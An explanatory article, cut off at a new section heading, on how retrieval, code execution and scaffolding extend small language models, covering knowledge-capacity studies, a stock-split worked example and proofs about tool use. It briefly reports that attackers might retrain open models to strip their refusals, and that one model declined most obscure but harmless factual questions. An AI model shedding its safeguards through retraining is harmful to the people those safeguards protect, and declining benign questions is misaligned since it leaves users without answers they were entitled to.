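# How retrieval, tools and scaffolds extend small language models

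## What a small model lacks and what can be added around it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which token, a word or piece of a word, is likely to come next. Repeating that step produces whole answers. Training sets the network's parameters, also called weights, and the largest models have hundreds of billions of them or more. A small language model has roughly ten billion or fewer, so it can run on a good laptop. It stores fewer facts than a large model and makes more mistakes in long chains of reasoning. Developers compensate outside the model by connecting it to a search engine, running the code it writes, and wrapping it in software that plans, checks and retries.

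There is no agreed size below which a language model counts as small. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper from NVIDIA researchers, calls a model small if it fits on a common consumer device and answers one user's requests fast enough to be practical. In 2025, most models below ten billion parameters met that definition. A survey, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), covers models of one to 12 billion parameters and includes a few near 20 billion. Under a hardware definition, larger models count as small as laptops improve, so a rule based on size has to specify a parameter limit and how to count parameters.

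### What the parameter count limits

How parameters are counted matters because many recent models use only some of them for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains parallel blocks called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two such models, which anyone can download. gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion total parameters and 32 experts in each layer. Its router picks four experts per token, so only 3.6 billion parameters are active for each token. gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion total parameters and 5.1 billion active. Total parameters determine how much memory a model takes up and how much it could store, while active parameters determine the arithmetic per token. gpt-oss-120b has as few active parameters as a small model, but its 60.8 GiB file is too large for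 it to count as one.

Everything a model can state without looking it up has to fit into its weights. The gpt-oss-20b file, at 12.8 GiB, is about 110 billion bits, which also have to encode grammar, programming languages and everything else the model uses. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why a model's stored knowledge is incomplete: the training data leaves things out, and models fail to memorise and use everything the data does contain. More parameters help with the second problem, but they can't supply facts newer than the training data, such as a share price from the week after the cutoff (June 2024 for the gpt-oss models).

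Size also affects reasoning. A model generates each token with one pass through a fixed stack of layers. A small model does little computation in each pass, so it has to write out longer calculations in steps that build on one another. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a 20-step problem without a mistake about 82% of the time. At 95% per step, this drops to 36%. These figures assume that errors are independent and go uncorrected, but much of the surrounding software is there to correct them.

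All the additions work through the context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once. Instructions, the question, fetched documents and the text the model has generated so far all share this window. For the gpt-oss models, it is 131,072 tokens, about the length of a book. *Context Scaling* (2026) treats the window as a limit on what the model can read, separate from what is stored in its weights. A small model with a long window can therefore use a lot of text that it never stored, as long as that text stays in the window.

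### One question through a toolchain

*Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses the question "What would $100 invested in Apple stock in 2010 be worth by 2020?" to show why a small model might need tools. The question is only an illustration, since the agents in the paper's experiments searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which could not have contained a price from 2020. Working through it with real prices is still useful, because the step where it goes wrong is instructive.

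A model on its own must recall two Apple share prices and any stock splits in between, then divide and multiply correctly. (A split replaces each share with several lower-priced ones, leaving the total value of the holding unchanged.) A large model may well have all of these facts in its weights, since people write about Apple so often. A small one may have only some of them. Either model will produce a fluent sentence with a dollar figure, and nothing in the sentence shows whether the model recalled the figure or invented it.

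A model uses tools in a cycle that Kang and colleagues call thought, action and observation. The scaffold, the software around the model, sends it the question, some instructions and a list of functions it may call. The model writes a short plan and then a call, as text, such as `web_search("Apple closing share price January 2010")`. The scaffold recognises the call, runs the search, adds the results to the context window and runs the model again. Wang and colleagues define a tool as a program that runs outside the model, with the model generating the call and its inputs.

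One search might return *Apple sets new all-time record high* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2010), which gives a closing price of $214.1 on 4 January 2010. Another might return *Apple stock reaches record high of $300 per share* (AppleInsider, 2020), which gives $300.35 on 2 January 2020. The model then writes `100 / 214.1 * 300.35`, and the Python interpreter runs this expression and returns about 140.28.

The arithmetic is right, but the answer is seven times too small because it leaves out a stock split. Apple (2014) announced a seven-for-one split in April 2014, and it took effect in June (Elmer-DeWitt, 2014, *Apple splits 7 to 1*). One share bought in 2010 had therefore become seven by January 2020. The correct line is `100 / 214.1 * 7 * 300.35`, which gives about $982.

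Neither tool would have caught the omission, because both searches returned true prices and the code ran without an error. Something has to prompt a third search, for splits: an association in the model's weights between old share prices and splits, a chance mention in a fetched page, or an instruction already in the scaffold. Even then, "by 2020" is ambiguous. If it means the end of the year, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Apple's Stock Price the Year You Were Born* (2021) gives a closing price of $132.69, but that price comes after another split, the four-for-one that Apple (2020) announced in July. Macrotrends' *Apple*, a page of yearly prices adjusted for splits and dividends, gives still higher returns.

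| Reading of the question | Calculation | Value of the $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2020, split overlooked (an error) | 100 ÷ 214.1 × 300.35 | $140 |
| Start of 2020, one split | 100 ÷ 214.1 × 7 × 300.35 | $982 |
| Start of 2020, one split and dividends | 100 ÷ 6.4319 × 72.6208 | $1,129 |
| End of 2020, both splits | 100 ÷ 214.1 × 28 × 132.69 | $1,735 |
| End of 2020, both splits and dividends | 100 ÷ 6.4319 × 129.4390 | $2,012 |

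The last four are all defensible, and a test that accepts only one of them will mark the other three as failures.

Visible failures are easier to handle. If the model copies the price into its code with the dollar sign attached, Python stops with an error message, which the scaffold adds to the context window so the model can try again. After a search that returns nothing useful, the model can rephrase the query. Kang and colleagues' software also samples several candidate actions at each step, discards those whose code fails to run, and keeps one whose output agrees with the majority. This filters out code with the stray dollar sign, but if most of the candidates leave out the split, the majority answer is $140. The scaffold also needs a step limit. Kang and colleagues allow five steps, and two price searches, a first calculation, a search for splits and a second calculation would use them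 all.

### Four kinds of addition

Retrieval supplies facts. In the simplest form, software fetches a few documents once, before the model begins to write. An agent like the one above searches as it works and can change its query after a poor result. Either way, retrieval helps only if the collection contains the fact, the query finds it, and the model uses it.

Code execution supplies exact computation, but the result will still be wrong if the formula is wrong. Wang and colleagues divide tools into those that compute, those that collect information from the environment, such as a clock or a weather service, and those that act on the environment, such as a function that posts to a website. They note that many tools do more than one of these jobs, and a code interpreter with a network connection can do all three.

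Scaffolding, which much of the literature calls a harness, is the software that organises the rest. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agentic large language model (LLM) as an LLM plus a harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, where the system keeps its notes, how it recovers from failures and when it may stop. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites a commercial example from Anthropic's documentation, in which the coding product Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it.

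These definitions usually count the tools as part of the harness. Separating the two is useful here, because a search engine and an instruction to plan supply different things that a small model lacks. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) divides scaffolding into planning, tool use, memory, structured reasoning and reflection (a prompt to evaluate each step after taking it). A developer can switch each one on or off, so one model has 32 possible configurations, and a score for "the model with a scaffold" applies to only one of them.

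A scaffold can also include calls to other models. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* points out that a language model can itself be a tool, and *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) lists routing rules, which assign each subtask to a model, among the parts of a harness. To the programmer, this is another function call, but it matters for any argument based on model size. A small model could pass the Apple question to a large one and copy the reply, and the answer would then depend on the large model's weights.

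### The claim that size is a guarantee

The claim under test is that a model with few parameters is limited in what it can do, so its size can serve as a guarantee. A law that exempted every model below some parameter count would depend on this claim. Such a rule is attractive because a regulator can read the count off the file before anyone deploys the model, without having to trust the developer's test results. But size is a guarantee only if it sets a limit that someone can state in advance and that still holds after strangers connect the model to whatever they like, which is a stronger condition than small models tending to do worse.

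*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* comes close to the opposite view. It argues that with modern training, prompting and tools, "capability — not the parameter count — is the binding constraint". But its case is economic. It argues that companies should hand the repetitive parts of an agent's work to cheap models, which only requires small models to be good enough at narrow tasks. That is compatible with the view that some tasks are beyond any small model, even with tools.

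A good deal turns on the word "bounded", which can mean three things.

A small model's limit can mean the limit on what its weights hold. This limit is the easiest to defend, because the weight file is finite and a search engine adds nothing to it. Users can retrain the model, and OpenAI warns that attackers might do so to get past an open model's refusals, but anything the model learns still has to fit into the same number of parameters.

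It can also refer to the computation done per answer. A model's size determines how much computation one pass through the network takes, but not how many passes it makes. The gpt-oss models have three reasoning levels, which the user sets with a keyword in the instructions, and a higher level makes the same weights write longer chains of reasoning before they answer. A scaffold can have a similar effect without changing that setting. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) suggests that asking Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to report a difficulty may prompt extra reasoning at the points where it is uncertain. Whoever runs the scaffold sets the limits on computation, such as the five steps above, and can raise them. Computation that the model hands to outside programs isn't counted, and one line of code can start a job that runs for days.

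Finally, "bounded" can refer to what the whole system can do. That depends on the tools, permissions and other models available to it, none of which can be read from the weights. Similarly, OpenAI called its gpt-oss document a model card rather than a system card because other people would build the models into many different systems and make their own decisions about safety. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) examines the assumption that an agent's behaviour can be inferred from the bare model's answers. That inference requires behaviour to stay the same across differences in inputs, outputs, interactions and internal processing. The paper is more about safety than ability, and it leaves the question open, but inferring that an agent is limited because its model file is small also assumes that what holds for the bare model holds for the agent.

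The claim is first about the weights and then about the whole system, with no argument connecting the two. In the Apple example, the user gets the answer even though the weights contain no more information about share prices than before. It is an empirical question whether this happens only with easy lookups or also with tasks that would worry a legislator.

### What each kind of evidence can show

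Measurements of stored knowledge quantify what a model's weights hold, but not anything outside them. A proof can apply to every model that meets its assumptions, including models nobody has built yet, but real models may not meet those assumptions. For example, a proof that some sequence of tool calls solves a problem doesn't show that a small model would find that sequence.

Controlled experiments change one thing at a time. By putting the document with the answer in the context window, researchers can tell whether a model failed to find a fact or failed to use it. Training experiments show whether a small model can learn to search and run code, but the teacher is often a much larger model, so it is hard to say how much of the ability is the small model's own. When researchers change the scaffold and keep the weights fixed, any difference beyond chance comes from the software or the extra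 computation it uses.

Benchmarks test complete systems on harder tasks, but the developers often write the reports themselves and choose the settings and the competing systems. Even so, one genuine success that others can check is enough to refute a claimed limit on what a small model can do with added tools. Repeated failures don't prove such a limit, because a better scaffold might later succeed with the same weights. Practical use, such as searching software for security flaws, gives the most direct evidence of what a toolchain can do in the world. However, it seldom includes a comparison run with another model or without the scaffold, so readers usually can't tell which part of the system produced the result.

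## Measurements of how much a small model can know

Researchers measure in bits how much knowledge a model's weights can hold. One bit can record the answer to a yes-or-no question, and recording one of n equally likely values takes log₂ n bits, so a founding year that could be any of about 500 takes 9 bits. To calculate how many bits a model has stored, researchers need to know how many its training data contained. Nobody knows that for web text, so the most precise studies train models on invented data.

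### Bits per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented up to 20 million people. Each was randomly assigned a birth date (67,200 options), birth city (200), university (300), major (100), employer (263) and pronoun (2), which together hold about 48 bits, not counting the person's name. They turned these facts into English sentences, trained models from scratch on them, and used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored. After enough training, this minimum was about 2 bits per parameter across a wide range of model sizes and shapes and many kinds of invented fact.

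Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much models can memorise by training them on random data in *How much do language models memorize?*. Each training sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. Random data has no patterns to learn, so if a trained model's predictions allow a sequence to be compressed below 704 bits, the model must have memorised some of it. They trained models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters on larger and larger sets of sequences. The models memorised the small sets completely, but on larger sets the total amount memorised stopped rising at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits stored no additional training data.

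The estimates differ partly because one is for facts that a model can use to answer questions and the other is for meaningless strings. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) uses the method of Morris and colleagues with random labels and reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measures adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers train on top of a finished model, and reports a lower bound of 2.00 bits per adapter parameter on a model of 1.5 billion parameters. The number of bits per parameter is uncertain by a factor of about four, but capacity grows roughly in proportion to parameter count wherever researchers have compared models of different sizes.

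At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 4 billion parameters could store 8 billion bits, or 1 gigabyte. At 3.6 bits it could store 1.8 gigabytes, and at 0.8 bits, 0.4 gigabytes. These are all extrapolations (the largest model in the noise experiments was 200 times smaller), but a gigabyte is a reasonable working figure. That is enough for more than 150 million of the invented biographies. The limit restricts only the total amount a small model can know, so a developer could choose to fill that gigabyte with a great deal about one narrow subject.

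### Why a 7B model does not know Wikipedia

By the same arithmetic, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that this is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks combined. They put Wikipedia at 4.5 billion words and the textbooks at fewer than 16 billion, and they "believe" the two together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. That works out at about two-thirds of a bit per word, a figure that rests on their judgement because they did not measure it. Even if they are right that the knowledge would fit, how much of it a real model stores depends on its training.

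The models needed about 1,000 exposures to each fact, usually in varied wording, to store 2 bits per parameter. With 100 exposures they stored 1 bit per parameter. Any large collection of text mentions the capital of the United States a thousand times, but not the founding year of a small town. Real training data also mixes useful facts with worthless text. When Allen-Zhu and Li added seven tokens of junk for every useful one, models that had seen each useful fact 100 times stored one-twentieth as much useful material. A 4-billion-parameter model with that loss would hold about 25 megabytes of useful facts, compared with a gigabyte at 2 bits per parameter. More exposures reduce the loss, and putting a source name such as wikipedia.org in front of useful passages cut it from twentyfold to twofold.

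Facts in the training data compete for limited space in a model. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters whose training data took up about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly one part in 2,000. In their experiments on real text, models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then lost some of those specifics as they learned general patterns that help with all text, a trade that suits a developer who wants a useful assistant.

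Compressing a finished model to run on a laptop, often by storing each weight in fewer bits, can also reduce how much it knows. Allen-Zhu and Li found no loss of knowledge at 8 bits per weight. At 4 bits, capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter with the compression method they tested. At that rate, a 4-billion-parameter model could hold about 350 megabytes of knowledge.

### Asking real models 1,400 questions

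Nobody can count the bits in a commercial model this way, but researchers can test what it knows by asking it questions. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Bojie Li, 2026, not the Li of the biography study) put 1,400 factual questions to 201 models, with 200 questions in each of seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy ones. Harder ones come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from bibliographies of computer scientists. For the bibliography questions, the model has to give a researcher's subfield and name one paper, system, institution or co-author.

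The questions fall into seven tiers, based on which of six reference models can answer them. The reference models range from Qwen 2.5 with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to a model's tier if that model answers it correctly and the next smaller one doesn't. The seventh tier holds the questions that none of the six could answer. A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores, and wrong answers and refusals score zero.

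| Tier | Size at which models should start to answer reliably | Sample question | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B | DeepSeek V3 (671B total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1–0.5B | What is the capital of Norway? | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| 2 | 0.5–7B | Who composed the Enigma Variations? | 79% | 96% | 99% |
| 3 | 7–32B | When was Hunan Normal University founded? | 26% | 51% | 96% |
| 4 | 32–235B | When was Lawrence Heritage State Park founded? | 7% | 26% | 89% |
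| 5 | 235B–1T | When was the town of Eliot, Maine, founded? | 6% | 3% | 64% |
| 6 | 1–10T | When was the Museu da Misericórdia founded? | 3% | 1% | 23% |
| 7 | above 10T | Into what water does the Bolshaya Khopa flow? | 13% | 1% | 10% |

Many of these facts are on Wikipedia, so the table also shows how much of Wikipedia real models of this size know. In theory, Llama 3.1 8B has enough capacity for tier five, but it correctly answers only 3% of the questions in that tier.

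Li then fitted a straight line to the 93 models whose weights are public and whose size is known, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

score in per cent ≈ 24.2 + 15.9 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

Scores rise by about 16 points with each tenfold increase in parameters, or nearly 5 points with each doubling. The fitted line predicts 33.8% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 4B scores 33.0%. The fit has an R² of 0.91, so size alone accounts for 91% of the variation in scores.

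The line can also be used to estimate a model's size from its score. To test this, Li left out each model in turn, refitted the line to the rest and estimated the missing model's size. The typical estimate was off by a factor of 1.48. Estimates were within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%. A range meant to include 90% of models extends by a factor of 3.2 in each direction, so a score typical of 4 billion parameters could come from a model with anywhere from 1.3 to 13 billion. Ministral 8B, for example, scores like a model with 23 billion parameters. A small model can score like a much larger one, but not like one 100 times its size.

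Extra reasoning hardly helps. Li compared 30 models with and without a thinking mode. The average gain was 2.3 points, and it disappeared in the seventh tier. More computation per answer can help a model recall a fact it half remembers, but it can't produce a fact the model hasn't stored.

### The Densing Law and facts that do not compress

Small models have improved very quickly on other tests. The Densing Law is a claim about the rate of that improvement. It uses a measure called capability density, which compares a model's actual size with the size a reference model would need to get the same benchmark scores. According to Li, density doubles about every 3.5 months, so a model with 7 billion parameters from 2026 matches one with 70 billion from 2023 on general benchmarks.

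If the Densing Law held for facts, a newer model should beat an older one of the same size on the 1,400 questions. Li's slope implies that the gain would be 1.29 points a month. Across 100 public models released between September 2023 and June 2026, he found a gain of 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval from −0.04 to 0.33. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero and far below the Densing Law's rate, but the data don't rule out a small improvement. At the top of the interval, a year's progress would raise recall as much as making a model 1.8 times as large, compared with nearly 11 times under the Densing Law.

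Li explains the difference by splitting what a model learns into two kinds. A procedure, such as adding numbers or following an instruction, works on endless inputs, and better training can produce a more compact version of it. An arbitrary fact has no compact version. That Eliot, Maine, dates from 1810 can't be inferred from anything else a model has learned, so the model has to use some of its capacity to store it. Li writes a model's parameter count as the sum of the parameters used for facts, procedures and language.

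Nobody has measured those shares, and experiments by Morris and colleagues suggest that a model's weights move between the two jobs during training. The split makes more sense as a claim about tasks. Li checked it with scores that developers had published for public models of known size. As the split predicts, at a fixed size, scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, rose by 2 points a month, while scores on SimpleQA, which asks for short facts, rose by 0.03. But the SimpleQA figure rests on ten models, and Li notes that well-known benchmarks end up in training data, so some of the rise on GPQA may be due to leakage rather than skill.

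### How far to trust the study

Li, the only author, is chief scientist of Pine AI, which makes AI assistants. He has said that his agent and Claude Code produced the first version in about four days, and that he posted it knowing it was premature. That version became widely known for estimating that GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters.

Sturb and LawrenceC (2026), in *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran the analysis. They found that the code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and they flagged 9.4% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong, often because several researchers share a name. Fixing both problems lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion. Li's revision, which stops penalising wrong answers and drops 89 questions, gives 4.7 trillion. The method cannot yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models.

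The flat trend over time did better. Sturb and LawrenceC tried to break it by controlling for developer and model family, by removing the thinking variants and the public reference models, and by scoring with and without the floor at zero. It survived every attempt. Their objection was to Li's claim to have falsified the Densing Law, since that law was never meant to cover the recall of rare facts. (They are also suspicious of the law itself, which in their account rests partly on a comparison with tiny in-house models.)

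Li's choice of questions is a bigger worry for the fit with size. He dropped about 15% of the candidates because a smaller reference model got them right and a larger one got them wrong. Some of those were bad questions, but this filter also builds a link between size and score into the test. Li reports that the fit holds when he leaves the reference models out of the regression, but this doesn't answer the objection, because the questions selected with them stay in. The sorting also seems to have been looser than described, since Qwen 2.5 7B scores 31% on the third tier, which by definition it should fail. SimpleQA is better evidence against the objection, because OpenAI built it without Li's filter and its scores also track size closely, with an R² of 0.90 on its ten models.

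Scoring refusals as ignorance causes a different error. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 85% of the tier-five questions, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, refused 15%. Sonnet 4's overall score was more than 20 points lower, but the difference in knowledge was probably smaller. If newer models refuse more often, the refusals could hide a real gain in knowledge and make the trend look flat. The first version offers a partial check because it deducted points for wrong answers, so a model could raise its score by refusing where it used to guess. The trend was flat there too. The check is only partial because refusing questions a model could answer correctly would lower its score under either rule.

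Guessing, by contrast, can raise scores, because a model that names the right subfield for an unknown researcher gets half a point without showing that it knows the person. On the most obscure tier, SmolLM2, with 360 million parameters, scores 18% and GPT-5.5 scores 20%, so that tier does not mainly measure knowledge.

The line may also be flat because developers aren't trying to store obscure facts, such as the founding years of museums, in small models, since few customers ask for them. Three years without improvement can't show that improvement is impossible. The capacity experiments are better evidence for a hard limit, and they put it well above what current small models know about the world. So a small model could know noticeably more than today's do if someone paid for the training, though not everything that a model a hundred times larger could be trained to know.

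### Total parameters count, not active ones

The same scores track a mixture-of-experts model's total parameters more closely than its active parameters. Among the 41 such models in Li's fit, total parameters explain 67% of the variation in scores and active parameters explain 41%. This is because a fact can be stored in an expert that is inactive most of the time and is activated when relevant words appear.

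Sturb and LawrenceC point out that part of this gap is an artefact, because most of the models have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and such a narrow range lowers R² by itself. Active parameters did only about 13% worse in the first version when measured by the error in guessing a model's size. The controlled experiment by Allen-Zhu and Li is more convincing. Their models with 32 experts used 8.8% of their parameters at a time, but stored only 1.3 times less knowledge than ordinary models with the same total number of parameters.

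Individual models agree with the total count. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 30 billion parameters, and the "A3B" in its name advertises the 3 billion that are active. It scores 44.8%. Qwen3 32B, which uses all its parameters for every token, scores 46.6%, while Llama 3.2 3B scores 31.8%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scores 43.5%, where Li's line gives 33% for its 3.6 billion active parameters and 45% for its total of 20.9 billion. (His results table wrongly lists the gpt-oss models as dense, the term for models without experts, but this doesn't affect their scores.)

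A model advertised by its active parameter count can therefore know as much as a model several times that size. A legal threshold based on active parameters would exempt gpt-oss-120b as a 5.1-billion-parameter model, although it answers these questions about as well as expected from its total of 117 billion parameters.

### Which gap lookup should fill

How likely a model is to store a fact in its weights depends on how often the training text states it. For 78 of the questions, Li found a correlation of 0.77 between the share of models that knew the answer and the number of visits to the subject's English Wikipedia page, a rough proxy for how much people write about the subject. Even for the best-known subjects, models gave the name 73% of the time but the founding year only 47% of the time, because few of the thousands of pages that mention a famous bridge say when it opened.

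A search engine can retrieve a fact that appears on only one page. If a small model didn't see a year often enough in training to learn it, the year may still be in the first paragraph of an article, and fetching it adds a few hundred tokens to the context. Small models also tend to have the common knowledge needed to start a search. Llama 3.1 8B answers 96% of the tier-two questions correctly, so it can usually identify what kind of thing to search for, although Gemma 3 4B misses a fifth of them.

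If the measurements are right, lookup should help a small model most with obscure facts. A proof supports this in principle, but whether small models use the text they retrieve has to be tested by experiment. The model also has to recognise when it needs to look something up. Models asked for founding years gave a wrong year 37% to 47% of the time, but they were wrong about capital cities less than 1% of the time. Google's smaller Gemma models almost never admit that they don't know. On the three hardest tiers, 89% to 97% of their failures are confident wrong answers. With these models, a scaffold that searches only when the model expresses doubt would seldom search.

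## Proofs about what tools add

Researchers have proved theorems about looking up facts, checking sums, running code and computing in many steps, and the assumptions behind each theorem matter as much as the theorem itself.

### Looking facts up

*Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models* (Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of answering questions about a database. A model can memorise the contents in its weights, or it can write a query and copy the result. Each fact in the database consists of a name, an attribute and a value, such as Thierry de Sienne, birthplace, Germany. (The version for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, is titled *Tool use is provably more scalable than in-weight memory*.)

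The limit on memorising comes from counting. A model with P parameters of b bits each has at most 2^(b × P) different settings of its weights. Each setting gives one fixed set of answers, so a model that could learn any possible database needs at least one setting for each. The number of possible databases grows exponentially with the number of names, N. Taking logarithms of both counts gives

P ≥ (N ÷ b) × (the sum, over all attributes, of log₂ of the number of possible values)

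In the paper's experiments, each person has a birthplace (7 possible values), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100). That comes to 31.2 bits per person, or 7.8 bits per fact. By this formula, a model with 4 billion 16-bit parameters could store at most 8.2 billion such facts. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, it would store about 1 billion, so the proof's limit is well above what training achieves. The proof applies only to arbitrary facts. When Houliston and colleagues made members of a family share birthplaces, addresses and occupations, smaller models could learn the same number of facts.

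For lookup, they design a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, with at most eight layers. It answers "Where was Thierry de Sienne born?" as follows.

1. It numbers the tokens and compares the start of the question with a fixed list of openings. If "Where was" is two tokens, each one that matches in the right place adds a half, and a mismatch subtracts 2. A total of exactly 1 identifies a question about birthplaces.
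2. It finds the question mark and subtracts the known length of "born?", which gives the length of the name.
3. It writes `FIND birthplace FOR`, copies the name from the question token by token, and stops at the right length.
4. The database returns "Germany", and the network copies this into a fixed sentence.

In this design, the same weights work whether the database holds a thousand people or a billion, so the parameter count doesn't limit how many facts the whole system can supply. It does limit the kinds of question the system can answer, because the network needs more parameters for each new attribute. The number of parameters needed grows at most in proportion to the square of the number of attributes.

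The proof assumes very regular questions: each attribute has one fixed wording, no opening phrase may appear inside another, and the name must appear exactly as the database lists it. The network could not answer "Which country does Thierry come from?" The Apple question from earlier is harder still, because it mentions neither share prices nor stock splits, so the network would have nothing to copy into a query. The database must also be structured and correct. The theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them.

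Houliston and colleagues therefore trained tiny two-layer models, with 2,000 to 600,000 parameters, and looked for the smallest one that could recall at least 95% of the facts. Without lookup, the required size rose by about 8.14 parameters per fact, or roughly 1 bit per parameter. With lookup, it rose until the database held about 1,000 facts and then stayed almost constant.

With fewer than 1,000 facts, the models memorised the database's contents even though they had access to it, and on unfamiliar databases they did worse than a model that gives the same answer to every question. With more than 1,000 facts, they learned to write queries that also worked on databases they had never seen. The theorem doesn't predict this threshold. Two layers were enough in practice, although the proof allows eight.

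They also fine-tuned existing models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters on 500 to 50,000 facts. Once the dataset was large enough, the models learned the query format in fewer than 20 training steps. Memorising took longer as the number of facts grew, and it lowered scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a passage, especially for the smaller models. Learning to query left those scores almost unchanged, although the training was slightly unstable and worked best when stopped early.

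### Checking sums

A scaffold that samples several answers needs a way to choose among them. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) ask how much a small model has to memorise to check the answers itself. Their theorem covers one task, judging whether an equation a + b = c is true. If a and b range from 0 to M − 1, there are about 2M³ possible equations, or 2 billion for numbers up to 999.

Memorisation here means mutual information, the number of bits the weights contain about the particular training examples. According to the paper's lemma, any nearly error-free checker without a tool must memorise an amount that grows at least as fast as M³, so doubling the range M multiplies the bound by eight. With a tool that always leads to the right verdict, the required amount falls to zero, because the weights no longer need to depend on the training examples.

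The lemma looks too strong. Its proof applies a theorem by Brown and colleagues (2021), under which memorisation grows with the size of the training set. That makes sense for arbitrary facts, but addition follows a rule, so adding digit by digit and carrying is enough to check all 2 billion equations. A learning algorithm that ignored its training data and always returned weights implementing this method would make no errors and memorise nothing, which contradicts a lemma about "any learning algorithm". The bound only makes sense for a learner that treats every sum as a separate fact.

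The paper's experiment also suggests that rules matter more than memory here. Kang, Jeong and Cho asked Llama models to check calculations with several three-digit numbers. As the calculations got longer, the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy dropped sharply, while the 3-billion-parameter model's stayed stable. Four three-digit numbers can form more than 600 billion combinations, far too many for either model to memorise, so the larger model had presumably learned a method. When the smaller model wrote code for an interpreter to run, most of its disadvantage disappeared, probably because the interpreter made up for an unreliable method rather than for missing facts.

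The zero for a checker with a tool follows almost directly from the theorem's assumption that the final verdict is always right. In *T1*, the model writes code for each check, the interpreter runs it, and the model turns the output into a verdict. The theorem therefore assumes that the model does both of its steps correctly.

Another theorem in the paper allows for errors by the checker. Suppose a model produces right and wrong answers equally often, and a checker approves right answers with probability q and rejects wrong ones with probability p. The theorem shows that raising p always raises the chance of ending up with a right answer. With four candidates and q = 0.9, raising p from 0.6 to 0.9 increases that chance from 68% to 85%, if the scaffold breaks ties at random. With unlimited candidates, the figures would be 69% and 90%, so more sampling can't make up for a poor checker. This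 calculation assumes that errors on different candidates are independent, which would not hold if, for example, every candidate left out Apple's stock split and a calculator approved them all.

### Running code

A language model gives some probability to almost any text, but most texts are so improbable that they never appear in practice. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, count a solution as reachable only if its probability is at least some threshold ε. They prove that tools make new solutions reachable.

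Their first proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary device that answers each new question with m random bits and gives the same answer whenever the question is repeated. A model with access to the oracle can copy its answer, while a model without access has to guess and is right with probability 2^(−m), about one in a million for 20 bits. A long enough answer pushes this probability below any threshold. Lin and Xu extend the argument informally to search, where it fits well. For example, if a share price from after the training cutoff could be any amount up to $1,000, to the nearest cent, a model without search or other clues has to guess among 100,000 possible values.

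A code interpreter is different, because it only does calculations that a model could in principle write out for itself. For this case, Lin and Xu's second theorem limits the number of tokens. Take the question of how many whole numbers from 1 to 10 million are divisible by the sum of their digits. (18 is one of them, because 1 + 8 = 9 and 9 divides 18.) With Python, one line is enough:

`sum(n % sum(map(int, str(n))) == 0 for n in range(1, 10_000_001))`

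This takes a few dozen tokens. For 10 billion numbers, the line would hardly be longer, although the interpreter would have to run about a thousand times as long. To follow the same method in text, the model has to write out all 10 million checks, which takes 100 million tokens at ten tokens each. The 131,072-token window of the gpt-oss models would be full after about 13,000 numbers. Even with an unlimited window and only one mistake per million checks, the model would have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of finishing without a mistake. The proof shows that for any token limit, there is a problem so large that the written steps no longer fit but the code still does.

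This theorem shows less than it seems to, because it rules out carrying out certain procedures in text but not reaching the answer another way. The paper treats two solutions as the same strategy only if they use the same underlying algorithm. For example, adding all the whole numbers up to 10 million one at a time would again take far too many tokens, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the sum, 50,000,005,000,000, in one line. The theorem applies to this question too, even though a model can easily answer it in text.

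Lin and Xu also claim that adding tools loses no solutions, since a model can always choose not to use them. But for the first theorem, they prove only that the old solutions keep a probability above zero, while the claim requires a probability of at least ε. Their experiment shows that this gap matters, because some problems were solved only without tools. They trained Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, to use Python, and compared it with a text-only version on 512 hard maths problems, with 256 attempts at each. The Python version alone solved 15.4% of the problems, and the text-only version alone solved another 1.8%. The text-only version seems to have been the original Qwen3-8B without the extra training, so Python may not account for the whole gain.

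### Writing out intermediate steps
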